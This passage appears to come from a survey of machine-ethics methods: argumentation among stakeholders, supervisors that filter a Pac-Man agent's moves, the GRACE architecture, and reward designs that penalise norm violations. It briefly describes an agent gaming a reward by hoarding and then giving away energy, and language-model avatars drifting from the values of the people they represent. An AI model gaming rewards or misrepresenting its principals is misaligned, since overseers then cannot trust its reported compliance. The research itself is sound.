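If the three stakeholders vote on each reason separately, the house calls the police, although two of them oppose the call. If they vote on the call itself, the house does not call, although a majority accepts each of the two reasons for calling. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma.

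Voting on the premises also treats the medical excuse as one opinion against two. In an argumentation framework, the excuse defeats the legal argument unless someone can answer it, however few people put it forward. Without E, the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}, and the house would not call the police. Argumentation seems the better way to decide whether a norm applies, since a majority can easily be wrong about the purpose of the smoking. It is also harder to manipulate, because making argument A three times has the same effect as making it once, whereas a family that registers as three separate stakeholders gets three votes.

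However, the stakeholders may still need to vote when they have to rank their values. Suppose the law ranks legality first, then responsibility, then privacy. The family's order is responsibility, privacy, legality, and the manufacturer's is privacy, legality, responsibility. Two of the three prefer legality to responsibility, two prefer responsibility to privacy, and two prefer privacy to legality, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda rule, which gives a value one point each time a stakeholder ranks another value below it, does not help because each value gets three points.

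Arrow's impossibility theorem describes a general difficulty in merging stakeholders' rankings of three or more options. If a rule for merging them respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair of options only by how stakeholders order that pair, one stakeholder's ranking always prevails.

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) examines whether stakeholders can avoid the problem by merging their graphs of successful attacks instead of their rankings. It proves a similar impossibility result. For example, if each attack needs the support of a fixed share of the stakeholders, the merged graph may not match any ranking of values. Merging the rankings always gives a graph that matches a ranking, but whether an attack succeeds can then depend on how stakeholders rank unrelated values.

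The stakeholders can settle by argument whether the smoking is medical, and then need to vote only on what they still disagree about. They can also vote before they know which cases will come up, which makes it harder to choose a ranking to suit a particular result.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* expects certification authorities to supply the values and their ranking when they approve a system, and suggests that users could set the ranking themselves if the system is not critical. In the smart home, the parents could then put responsibility first and never have the police called, which would leave the law with little influence as a stakeholder. *The Jiminy Advisor* does not rank values but takes its priority norms as given, so someone still has to decide when the law outranks the household.

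### What stakeholders would disclose

Jiminy depends on stakeholders revealing their reasons, but they may do better by hiding some, even while arguing for the same action. Under the elitist principle, the two sides in the smart home example tie because both mention health, the lowest-ranked value. If the parents omit health from their argument, their side's lowest value becomes "good to customers", which outranks health, so the house doesn't call the police. If the law's argument omits health, its lowest value becomes legality, and the house calls the police whatever the parents do.

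A stakeholder can also benefit from leaving out a whole argument. In the speaker example, the household has a privacy norm that defeats its own norm about reporting dangers. If the household cares most about reporting, it can withhold the privacy norm. Jiminy's first step then produces only one preferred extension, which includes reporting the danger.

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, were the first to treat the choice of argumentation rules as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good outcome. In their model, all parties decide at the same time which arguments to reveal, and each wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. They prove that with sceptical acceptance, revealing everything is each party's best strategy only if the graph's shape meets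 certain conditions. The designer of a real supervisor can't count on the stakeholders' norms to form such a graph. A later paper, *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, considers parties that each care about one particular argument, and parties that lie as well as hide arguments.

Disclosure also gives an advantage to whoever writes their norms last. *Building Jiminy Cricket* gives the example of a user who adds norms after seeing those of the manufacturer and the law. Bench-Capon's paper shows how to do this when a dispute concerns only two values. For instance, a party can defeat an argument that is accepted under every ranking of the values by attacking it directly with a new argument that promotes the same value. In Hal's case, adding one argument, e, turned Carla's compensation from a matter of preference into something every audience must accept.

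One remedy is to have all stakeholders submit their norms at the same time and publish them afterwards. Liao and colleagues expect publication to expose biased norms to scrutiny from the other stakeholders. But publishing the norms conflicts with Alcaraz's proposal to keep the stakeholder models private. A company that has to publish its norms may also submit only those that look good.

The judge can also design the rules to reveal what the parties know. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who consults two economists with opposite views on the minimum wage. Of 40 relevant wage rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more supporting examples. Both can produce a few genuine ones, so asking for a few doesn't show who has more.

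The politician can instead publish a random ranking of all the possible examples and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked one. If each economist submits a single example, the economist with less evidence wins only 20% of the time. This error becomes less likely as the evidence becomes more one-sided. However, deciding whether any rule would always pick the right side is NP-complete.

This method could help with disputed facts, such as how often taxis block buses at a certain spot. It is much less suitable for norms, because a stakeholder can write as many as it likes, and having more norms isn't evidence that the stakeholder is right.

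### Writing it all down

The smart home needed eight norms, a standpoint from the child, a value for each norm and a ranking of six values to decide whether to make one phone call. The stakeholders also have to foresee which situations might be sensitive, and they need a shared vocabulary so that Jiminy can recognise when their norms conflict. *The Jiminy Advisor* suggests that an engineer could ask each stakeholder to fill in tables that link situations to features and features to decisions. This is manageable for a house with a few sensors and three possible responses, but would be a lot of work for a general-purpose assistant.

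Language models could do some of this work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which they extract candidate arguments from text and an argumentation framework determines which ones are acceptable. According to the paper, strategic exchanges also require negotiation policies and models of deceptive dialogue.

In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents argue for different objectives in software design. When they negotiate in pairs, the resulting graphs have no cycles, but arbitration across pairs introduces cycles, and grounded and preferred semantics can then give different results. How the discussion is organised can therefore determine whether there is a tie to break.

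A language model that speaks for a stakeholder may also drift from that stakeholder's views. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that when models reach a consensus on who is to blame in a moral dilemma, the values they invoke become more alike. That may be welcome among people, who are free to change their minds. But if the parents' avatar adopted the law's values during the debate, the house could report unanimous support for calling the police when the parents had never agreed to it.

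## Checking a trained agent's choices before it acts

Once the stakeholders have settled which norms apply, the least intrusive way to make the agent follow them is to leave the trained policy unchanged and remove the forbidden actions from its options. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a supervisor that does this with SPINdle, the theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They tested it more thoroughly in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

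The test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze that contains 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 point for each move. Eating all the food wins the game and earns another 500 points. A ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the game, but if Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become frightened and he can eat them for 200 points each. "Vegan" Pac-Man has to obey one extra norm against eating ghosts. This is a useful test because the norm forbids something that the reward encourages.

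### From a position to a list of permitted moves

At every turn, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are frightened, and the moves available (north, south, east, west or stop). None of these moves is called "eat a ghost", so constitutive norms have to make the connection. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a frightened ghost is two squares to the north, at (2,5). The supervisor's theory then includes these rules:

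- pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → north_range
- ⇒ O(¬eat)
- frightened, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)

The rule for north_range applies because a move north would take Pac-Man to (2,4), and the ghost could move onto the same square. O(¬eat) is the vegan norm. The last rule extends the ban on eating to the move that might lead to it, so SPINdle derives O(¬north). It derives no ban on going south or stopping, so the supervisor passes both to the policy as permitted moves, and the policy picks the one with the higher Q-value. If the move with the highest Q-value overall is already permitted, the supervisor changes nothing.

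The ghost might have wandered off, in which case going north would have been harmless. Neufeld and colleagues chose to be cautious and count any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

The supervisor generates new rules about positions each turn, because storing one for every possible pair of squares would slow the prover down. The theory rarely exceeded 50 rules, and SPINdle processed it on a laptop in 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most.

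### When every move is forbidden

Pac-Man sometimes gets stuck in a corridor with a frightened ghost on each side. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by assuming, for each available move in turn, that the move is obligatory and running the prover again. Rules that forbid the move count as defeated. The move's score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and the policy chooses among the moves with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

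Counting broken rules treats all rules as equally important. For the car stuck at the end of the one-way street, trespassing, reversing and waiting each break one rule, so they tie and the policy picks whichever has the highest Q-value. If the designer had written the stopping ban as two rules, waiting would score worse than trespassing. A supervisor for real traffic would need to weight the rules.

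The same procedure can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, because it assumes each move before judging it. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They replayed a recorded position in which going west, going east and stopping all risked eating a ghost. With the new rule, going west or east counted as breaking two norms, and the supervisor recommended only stopping.

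Comparing violations this way took 46 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. That is fast enough for Pac-Man, but a car that chooses an action ten times a second would sometimes get its answer too late.

### A thousand games

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies for 250 games each. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt frightened ghosts. The "safe" policy could not distinguish frightened ghosts from ordinary ones during training, so it learned to avoid both. Each row below covers 1,000 test games.

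| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 7 | 60 |
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 5 | 15 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Vegetarian (only blue ghosts protected) | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Vegan, no power pellets | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
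| Vegan, no areas around power pellets | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

With the supervisor, the hungry policy ate 43 ghosts instead of about 1,740 and won almost as many games as it did unsupervised. Its average score fell by 398 points, but about 339 of those were rewards for ghosts it no longer ate.

However, a single ban is a fairly easy test. The safe policy ate only 67 ghosts without a supervisor and scored about the same as the supervised hungry policy. Neufeld and colleagues also cite a policy that Noothigattu and colleagues trained in 2019 to follow the vegan norm. That policy averaged 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games and scored slightly higher, at 1,268.5.

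The supervisor is more useful when the norms change. To turn vegan Pac-Man into vegetarian Pac-Man, the experimenters only had to delete the rule against eating the orange ghost. Under the hungry policy, Pac-Man then ate orange ghosts but not blue ones. A policy trained to follow the vegan norm would have needed retraining.

The supervisor saves a report whenever no permitted move is left, and these reports explain the 43 ghosts. In nearly every case, Pac-Man was trapped between two frightened ghosts with no side exit. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the only other position with no permitted move is a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. The violations therefore came from earlier moves, each permitted at the time, that led Pac-Man into a trap.

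One way to prevent such traps is to stop the ghosts from becoming frightened. When the experimenters banned Pac-Man from the squares with power pellets, it ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but the banned squares created new dead ends where ordinary ghosts could catch it. The policy had been trained without the ban, so it kept heading for those squares. When the ban ruled out its first choice, its second was sometimes to stand still, and it could stay there until a ghost arrived. Banning the whole area around each power pellet made the game impossible to win because it put some of the food out of reach.

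### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a similar division for agents of almost any design, including language models. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt" and has three parts. A moral module uses explicit rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision module, which contains the original agent, proposes a specific action. A guard then checks the proposal and blocks it if it is not one of the permissible kinds. A moral adviser outside the system, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, can object to what the agent did and give a reason, which the moral module turns into a new rule.

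The moral module reasons about kinds of action, such as "report the risk", that may take many steps. The decision module works one step at a time, for example by dialling a number. Jahn and colleagues argue that people have reasons to respect privacy, for example, but not to produce a particular string of words.

Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. They use it for illustration and stress that they don't endorse deploying such systems yet. Its rules are defaults of the kind Horty describes, and it starts with two:

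- d1: If information is private, protect it.
- d2: If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. (This has priority over d1.)

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private, which triggers d1, and the message contains no wish, so the moral module permits only actions that protect the location. The assistant can't get effective help without revealing where the patient is, so it does nothing. The guard approves this because inaction discloses nothing. The patient gets no help, even though all three modules have worked as designed.

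The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module has no such rule, so it adds one:

- d3: If harm is foreseeable, report it.

It also ranks d3 above every default that the criticised case triggered, which here means only d1.

Now the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. This triggers all three defaults. Reporting the risk conflicts with protecting the location, but d3 outranks d1, so privacy no longer prevents reporting. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked d2 against d3. The moral module therefore permits either following the wish or reporting the risk and leaves the choice to the decision module. In the paper's example, the decision module chooses to report and proposes a phone call. The guard would block the call if, for instance, the number did not belong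 to an emergency service.

The guard's test has a gap, because an action passes if it fits at least one permissible kind. Suppose the assistant must protect the patient's location and respect a wish not to talk about family. Read literally, the test would let it reveal the location as long as it didn't talk about family. The moral module could prevent this by grouping duties that belong together and having the guard check the whole group. In the second message, d3 defeats the duty to protect the location even if the assistant decides not to report, so the assistant could leave the patient alone and still tell a third party where the patient is. The privacy duty needs to apply whenever the assistant doesn't report.

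### The argument for separation

Jahn and colleagues object to agents that handle goals and norms in a single policy, which they call the "flattening problem". Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent in a sensitive setting has to pursue its goal and also meet moral, legal and other requirements. These call for different kinds of reasoning and can conflict.
2. The usual design compresses all of this into one policy that turns the agent's internal state into an action.
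3. With such a policy, people can't see the grounds for a decision, challenge a particular norm or check compliance without checking the whole policy. Norms that the policy contains only implicitly also tend to fail in new situations.
4. People need to be able to understand, challenge and verify decisions that have serious consequences.
5. A separate module with explicit rules makes this possible.
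6. Normative reasoning should therefore have its own module.

Premises 2 to 5 are enough to support a separate module, so the argument doesn't depend much on the first premise, which is the most philosophical. Even if a taxi company put fares and fines on a single scale and its taxis behaved well, a cyclist hit by one of them could not tell from the Q-values which traffic rules the taxi had taken into account, or dispute the company's reading of those rules.

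The claim in premise 3 about new situations needs testing against a merged policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) reports such a comparison for a forerunner of GRACE. A simulated robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge and could push them off, and people may fall into the water and drown. The robot has one default against pushing people and another for rescuing them. A programmed judge taught it to prioritize rescue.

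Over 1,000 test runs, the robot delivered every parcel and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs where someone fell in. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when the two duties conflicted. Dargasz also trained a second robot with one policy and one reward that combined the delivery with both duties. This robot delivered every parcel, carried out all 874 rescues that came up in its own 1,000 runs, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It also went to the spot where the person was going to fall in and waited there.

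The merged policy had better outcomes on this map. Dargasz points out that it relied on details of the map, whereas the rule that rescue comes first also applies elsewhere. But that rule can still guide the robot poorly, as another test showed. Every run began with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in. When the drowning risk was 10% per step, the robot arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone into the water in 456. At 30% per step, it arrived in time in only 413 runs and pushed someone into the water in 450. The robot rushed ahead in both cases because its ranking of rescue first ignored the odds. Dargasz concedes that people may find this ranking harder to accept at the higher risk.

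The comparison supports premise 5 better than it supports the claim about new situations. Anyone who dislikes the robot's behaviour can read the ranking that led to it and argue for a different ranking, which is impossible with the rival's single policy.

### Facts from a learned module

That advantage applies only to the explicit part of the system. In Pac-Man, the game supplies the exact position of every ghost, but the therapy assistant has to work out from a message whether harm is foreseeable, and real patients are often less direct than the one in the example. If the assistant misreads "I won't need next week's appointment", d3 is not triggered, the guard finds nothing wrong, and the records show a compliant conversation.

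Something similar happened to Dargasz's robot. A neural network estimated whether each step would push someone off a bridge, and a filter removed any step the network rated above 0.8. There were two bridges, and during training a person always stood on the left-hand one. When Dargasz moved the person to the right-hand bridge, the network no longer recognised the danger. The robot pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs and detected no conflict between its duties.

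A network that works as trained may still apply a norm differently from the judge. The judge took the duty not to push anyone to mean staying off the bridge while someone was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid actual pushes, so the robot still walked onto occupied bridges.

One argument for separation is that such errors are easier to find and fix when each task has its own module. Developers can test a harm detector on labelled messages without running the whole assistant. GRACE also compares the adviser's criticism with the list of permitted actions to find which module was at fault. This helps, but the correction that Jahn and colleagues work through adds a missing rule. If the assistant already has d3 but failed to recognise that it applied, adding d3 again won't help, so the system also needs a way to tell whether it lacked a rule or missed a fact.

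### Conflicts that nobody has ranked

The hardest and most serious decision in the therapy example is whether to report the risk of self-harm or respect the patient's wish. GRACE leaves this decision to the learned module, which, according to Jahn and colleagues, might take its own therapeutic goal into account. This brings back the mixture of goals and norms that they set out to avoid.

They see an advantage in this arrangement because the learned module can estimate how great the risk is and whether an intervention would work. Dargasz's results with different drowning risks suggest that such estimates matter. The adviser can also settle the conflict afterwards by ranking d3 above d2, but by then the patient has already gone to the park. The new ranking would also apply to every other foreseeable harm, such as when a patient plans to run a marathon on a bad knee and asks the assistant to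 keep the plan private.

For an unranked conflict this serious, it would be better to alert a human and pass on the learned module's risk estimate. The Pac-Man supervisor also lets the learned policy settle ties, while Alcaraz's judge treats an undecided norm as rejected. Both defaults are tolerable in a Pac-Man game or a parking decision, but neither is a good way to decide whether to call for help.

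### Filtering one step at a time

The Pac-Man experiments had shown that a policy can get stuck when a filter removes its preferred move. Dargasz measured this effect in a version of the bridge test with two bridges, the left one permanently blocked by a person. The robot had learned to take the left bridge because it was shorter. When Dargasz switched on the filter only after training, the robot kept trying to step onto that bridge and the filter kept stopping it. It pushed nobody but delivered none of its 1,000 parcels. When the filter was also on during training, the robot learned to use the other bridge and delivered all 1,000 parcels, again without pushing anyone.

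Training with the filter on therefore solves the problem, at least on this small map, but it gives up part of the supervisor's main advantage, that norms can change without retraining. How much retraining is needed depends on the norm. Dargasz explains that if the robot learned only after its initial training that it must not push people, it would need a new danger network and would have to relearn its delivery route. A new duty to rescue people would require only a rescue network, since it would not affect how the robot delivers parcels.

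Another remedy is to add norms that keep the agent away from places where it could get trapped. The extra norms didn't reduce vegetarian Pac-Man's win rate, which was 90.1% with them and 89.3% without. But vegan Pac-Man did far worse when the extra norms covered the power pellets. Neufeld and colleagues accept that designers won't always be able to find suitable norms, and say that the agent should ideally plan ahead to avoid violations.

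GRACE could in principle check further ahead, because its rules apply to courses of action instead of single steps. The guard would then have to determine whether dialling a number begins a successful report, and Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that this check may only be probabilistic. They leave the logic for describing courses of action to future work.

They also have not evaluated GRACE yet. They plan to measure how much it slows an agent down, how reliably the agent follows the norms and how well the system learns from real human advisers. They cite two programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the design is feasible, but give no results for either. The therapy case is so far a worked example, and nobody has shown that the assistant would recognise a patient in danger.

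## Training an agent on violations as well as rewards

When vegan Pac-Man ate a ghost under supervision, it was usually because of a move the supervisor had permitted several steps earlier. An agent that receives verdicts during training can learn to avoid such moves, but the verdicts must first be converted into numbers. The method of conversion affects whether the agent treats a norm as binding or as one more penalty to weigh against rewards.

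### A score for each moral value

*AJAR* (2023) presents a framework in which judging agents supply rewards, and applies it to sharing energy responsibly in a smart grid. An agent might represent a household and decide how much energy to consume, store or buy. Each judging agent handles one moral value, such as environmental sustainability, using its own argumentation graph. Some arguments in the graph support the household's behaviour, some count against it, and neutral ones only attack other arguments. In an example from Alcaraz, who helped to develop the framework, "high gas emissions" counts against sustainability, but the neutral argument "not often activated" can defeat it.

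After each action, the judging agent discards the arguments that are false in the current situation and computes the grounded extension of the rest. It then counts the favourable and unfavourable arguments in the extension. One way to turn the counts into a score is

score = favourable / (favourable + unfavourable),

with a score of ½ if there are none of either. A further function, such as an average, merges the scores for all the values with the reward for the agent's main task.

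The thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* stresses that the score should be finely graded, because an agent may abandon an improvement that doesn't raise its reward. It suggests separate arguments for consuming 10%, 20% and 30% more than average. Suppose all three count against a household and one other argument counts in its favour. A household that consumes 35% more than average then scores ¼, and cutting the excess to 27%, 15% and 5% raises the score to ⅓, ½ and 1. Without the favourable argument, the score would be 0 at 35%, 27% and 15%, so the formula doesn't guarantee a graded score.

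Arguments make it easier to find out why an agent has learned something undesirable. In the chapter's example, an agent hoards energy at one step so that it can give it away at the next and earn a reward for generosity. Rewards alternating between 0.2 and 0.8 would show only that something was odd, whereas the accepted arguments would show the hoarding and the giving. The designer could then add an argument about earlier hoarding that attacks the one about generosity.

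### The price of a violation

Merging the scores lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. A household that scores 1 on one value and 0 on the other has the same average as one that scores ½ on both. Alcaraz accepts such compromises for ethics but not for norms, because a large enough reward can then outweigh the penalty for a violation, as it did when the taxi's fine was too small.

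Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't help. It would turn a reward of −5 into 0, so the agent would gain from the violation, and a second violation would bring no further penalty. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 has the first problem again, because half of a very large reward is still large.

The objection is weaker when the task reward has a known limit, as it does in most simulations. A large enough punishment will then deter every avoidable violation, but the designer still has to work out how large, and an excessive punishment can cause other problems.

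### Counting violations separately

Neufeld's learning agent keeps two Q-functions, so its designer does not have to decide how much task reward would offset a violation. Q_R estimates future task reward in the usual way. Q_V estimates future violations from a separate signal, which is −1 for each violation and 0 if there is none. A Q_V of −2 therefore means that the agent expects two violations if it takes the action now and behaves as lawfully as possible afterwards. Alcaraz combines this agent with the judge and its avatars in an architecture called π-NoCCHIO.

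The agent chooses by lexicographic selection. It keeps the actions with the highest Q_V, and only then compares their Q_R. In the earlier example of the taxi with a customer waiting and a parking spot nearby, Alcaraz gives each action a Q_V as well:

| Action | Q_R (reward) | Q_V (violations) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | +100 | −1 | Removed in the first round |
| Drive to the spot at 70 kph | +80 | −1 | Removed in the first round |
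| Drive to the spot at 50 kph | +60 | 0 | Chosen |
| Drive to the spot at 30 kph | +40 | 0 | Removed in the second round |

The taxi drives to the parking spot at the speed limit, and would do so even if the illegal stop were worth a million points. If every action involved a violation, it would choose an action with the fewest expected violations. The filter in the previous section couldn't minimize violations at later steps, because the policy behind it had learned nothing about them.

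In the basic version, speeding and illegal stopping count equally. Alcaraz offers two ways to distinguish them. The judge can return a larger negative number for violating a more serious norm, though enough minor violations will still outweigh a serious one. Alternatively, each norm can have its own signal and a place in a ranking, so that no number of minor violations outweighs a serious one.

Discounting future violations can lead an agent to commit more of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps away count as about 0.7 of a violation now, so an agent would avoid one violation now even if that led to two ten steps later. Alcaraz therefore recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations when each run has a fixed end.

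### Two million steps on a small grid

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each of which is road, pavement or wall. The agent is a taxi that can move in four directions at two speeds. Its task is to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building, which earns 100 points. It loses 1 point for each slow move, half a point for each fast move, and 10 points for hitting a wall. One passenger is waiting on the road. Another is at a parking spot, and the taxi loses 5 points for collecting this one, to reflect the passenger's extra walk.

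Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The avatars of the taxi company and the police supply the exceptions and counter-exceptions. The taxi trained for two million steps and took at least 10% of its actions at random to keep exploring.

In the first variant, the trained taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It lost the other two because it observed the time only in blocks of five steps. It couldn't determine exactly when morning would turn into day, which affects whether a taxi is in service, and took a step back instead of collecting its passenger.

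The second variant removed the penalty for driving without a passenger and added a reward for collecting one. The taxi again committed no violations and earned the maximum of 140.5 points, partly by waiting until evening, when an exception let it drive fast. Its average reward fell early in training. It first learned to collect the passenger on the road, then learned that this was a violation, and only later found the passenger at the parking spot.

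In a third variant, an operator could override the exception to the speed limit, and this override happened at random 10% of the time. The taxi's state included a label for the override, and the taxi learned to slow down when the label was present. An operator can therefore switch a learned norm on or off after training, but adding a new norm requires retraining because the taxi would not have learned how to respond to its label. An intruder could also switch norms off, so Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive ones out of the operator's control.

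These tests show that an agent can learn from verdicts that depend on several parties' exceptions, but they provide little evidence about larger problems. The first variant has at most 2,400 states (100 squares, 12 blocks of time, and a passenger on board or not), so the taxi had time to try each action in each state about 100 times. Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching a single run.

The tests also don't compare the two Q-functions with a single merged reward, which is the comparison that matters most for justifying that design. Both agents in the experiment counted violations separately and differed only in how strictly they avoided them. With rewards this small, a taxi trained on one merged reward might have done equally well with a penalty of a few hundred points per violation.

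### When any risk outweighs any reward

Lexicographic selection has an awkward consequence when the results of an action are uncertain. Alcaraz illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A Q_V of −0.2 could mean a 20% chance of a single violation. Strict selection picks action a, and would still pick it if action c had a Q_V of −0.0001 and a reward of a million. Strict selection can also reject an action because of a learning error, since the estimates for two equally lawful actions are rarely exactly equal after finite training.

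In response, Alcaraz proposes a tolerance margin, δ. The agent keeps every action whose Q_V is within δ of the best available value, then chooses the one with the highest reward. With δ = 0.3, it keeps a and c and chooses c. In a fourth variant of the grid, a small patch of pavement offered a shortcut. The strict taxi stayed on the road, while a taxi with δ = 1 drove over the pavement, earning more reward but committing one violation.

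A margin of 1 lets the agent commit a violation, so a designer would want a much smaller margin for anything dangerous. Violations can add up even with a small margin, because Q_V is calculated as if the agent will behave as lawfully as possible from the next step on, but the agent can use the margin again at that step. Ten decisions that each add a 20% chance of a violation lead to two expected violations, even though each decision is within a margin of 0.3.

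Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst Q_V. At 10%, the margin in the example is 0.1, so the agent chooses a. Adding a fourth action with a Q_V of −10 would raise the margin to 1, and the agent would then choose b, which it expects to lead to a full violation. The fourth action changes the agent's choice even though the agent would never take it. A fixed margin avoids this problem. A separate margin for each norm would let the designer tolerate more risk of an illegal stop than of a collision.

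### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Other researchers have kept a single merged reward and worked on making its punishments reliable. They start from the restraining bolt, a 2019 technique named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes conditions in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and the agent earns an extra reward for satisfying those conditions.

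*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows why this can fail for norms. In the paper's example, a merchant collects wood and ore, sells them at a market and may meet bandits on the way. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it. One norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the restraining bolt gives the merchant r points at every step where it complies.

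A merchant in the bandits' area has three possible policies. The merchant can obey the norm and deliver only ore, break it and deliver both ore and wood, or stay put and keep trying to escape, which always fails. The third policy ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points, but the merchant collects r on each attempt because it takes no wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying beats breaking the norm only if r is more than 103.14, and beats staying put only if r is less than 59.99, so no value of r makes obeying the best of the three policies.

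The normative restraining bolt instead subtracts r when the merchant violates the norm and does nothing otherwise. To deter the merchant from taking wood, r still has to exceed 103.14, but it has no upper limit because staying with the bandits no longer earns anything.

The designer now has to describe violations instead of compliance. In the table, ♢ means "at some point", U means "until", and d is a deadline.

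| Type of obligation | Example | Violation condition |
|---|---|---|
| Do p whenever q holds | Give up your goods when bandits attack | ♢(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Once q holds, maintain p until d | After an illegal stop, keep the hazard lights on until the taxi moves off | ♢(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Once q holds, achieve p before d | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | ♢(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

The last condition is true if the merchant is at home at some point and then doesn't reach the market until after sunset. A program converts each condition into a small automaton, a machine with a few states such as "has left home, hasn't reached the market". The agent also observes the current state of each automaton, so it can learn norms that depend on past events. After a violation the automaton resets, so that the agent can be punished for the next one.

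### Fences, exceptions and sunset

The separate conditions suit contrary-to-duty obligations. One of the merchant's norms is to keep out of dangerous areas, and another is to give up all goods if attacked in one. If a designer combined both norms into a single formula for compliance, entering a dangerous area would make the formula false whatever the merchant did next. With a bolt, the merchant loses 5 points for entering and another 120 if it is attacked and doesn't give up its goods. When the only road led through a dangerous area, the trained merchant went in and gave up the goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although there were more resources that way.

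Exceptions work by giving back the points lost to a punishment. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet. It took wood exactly once. In a third test, a 50-point punishment for missing the sunset deadline made the merchant take a shorter, less profitable route.

Refunds need more care than exceptions in an argumentation graph because refunds add up. Suppose the taxi loses 100 points for stopping, with one full refund for taxis on duty and another for vehicles that a police officer has waved over. An on-duty taxi that an officer waves over gets both refunds and gains 100 points overall. The designer can prevent this by writing both exceptions into one condition, but has to notice the overlap first. In a graph, a second exception has no further effect once the first has defeated the norm. Having the judge decide whether there was a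 violation, and basing the punishment on that decision, would avoid the problem.

Neufeld and colleagues found the punishments by trial and error. That was manageable for two norms on a small map, but it doesn't guarantee that the same punishments would work elsewhere.

### Working out the punishments

The ordered version of the technique replaces trial and error with an algorithm. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the designer only ranks the norms. Each norm becomes a separate objective with its own Q-function, and the merchant's profit is ranked last.

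The algorithm first computes all the policies that would be best under some combination of punishments. It then selects the one with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, using the second norm to break ties, and so on down the ranking. Finally, it solves linear inequalities to find the smallest punishments that make this policy better than all the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these punishments respects the ranking, though later violations carry less weight in the proof.

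This largely answers the objection that a reward can outweigh the punishment for a violation, because the algorithm calculates the punishments from the rewards available in the environment. The answer holds only for that environment, so if the price of ore doubled, the algorithm would have to run again.

In the main test, the merchant's more important norm was to reach the market before sunset and the less important one was to avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the next. The computed punishments were 15.5 points for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The less important norm had the larger punishment, so the size of a punishment is a poor guide to a norm's importance. This is presumably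 because reaching the market also earns money, whereas the merchant loses resources by avoiding danger.

For the two norms about bandits, the algorithm found that 2.9 and 67.7 points were enough. The earlier choices of 5 and 120 were each more than 70% higher than necessary.

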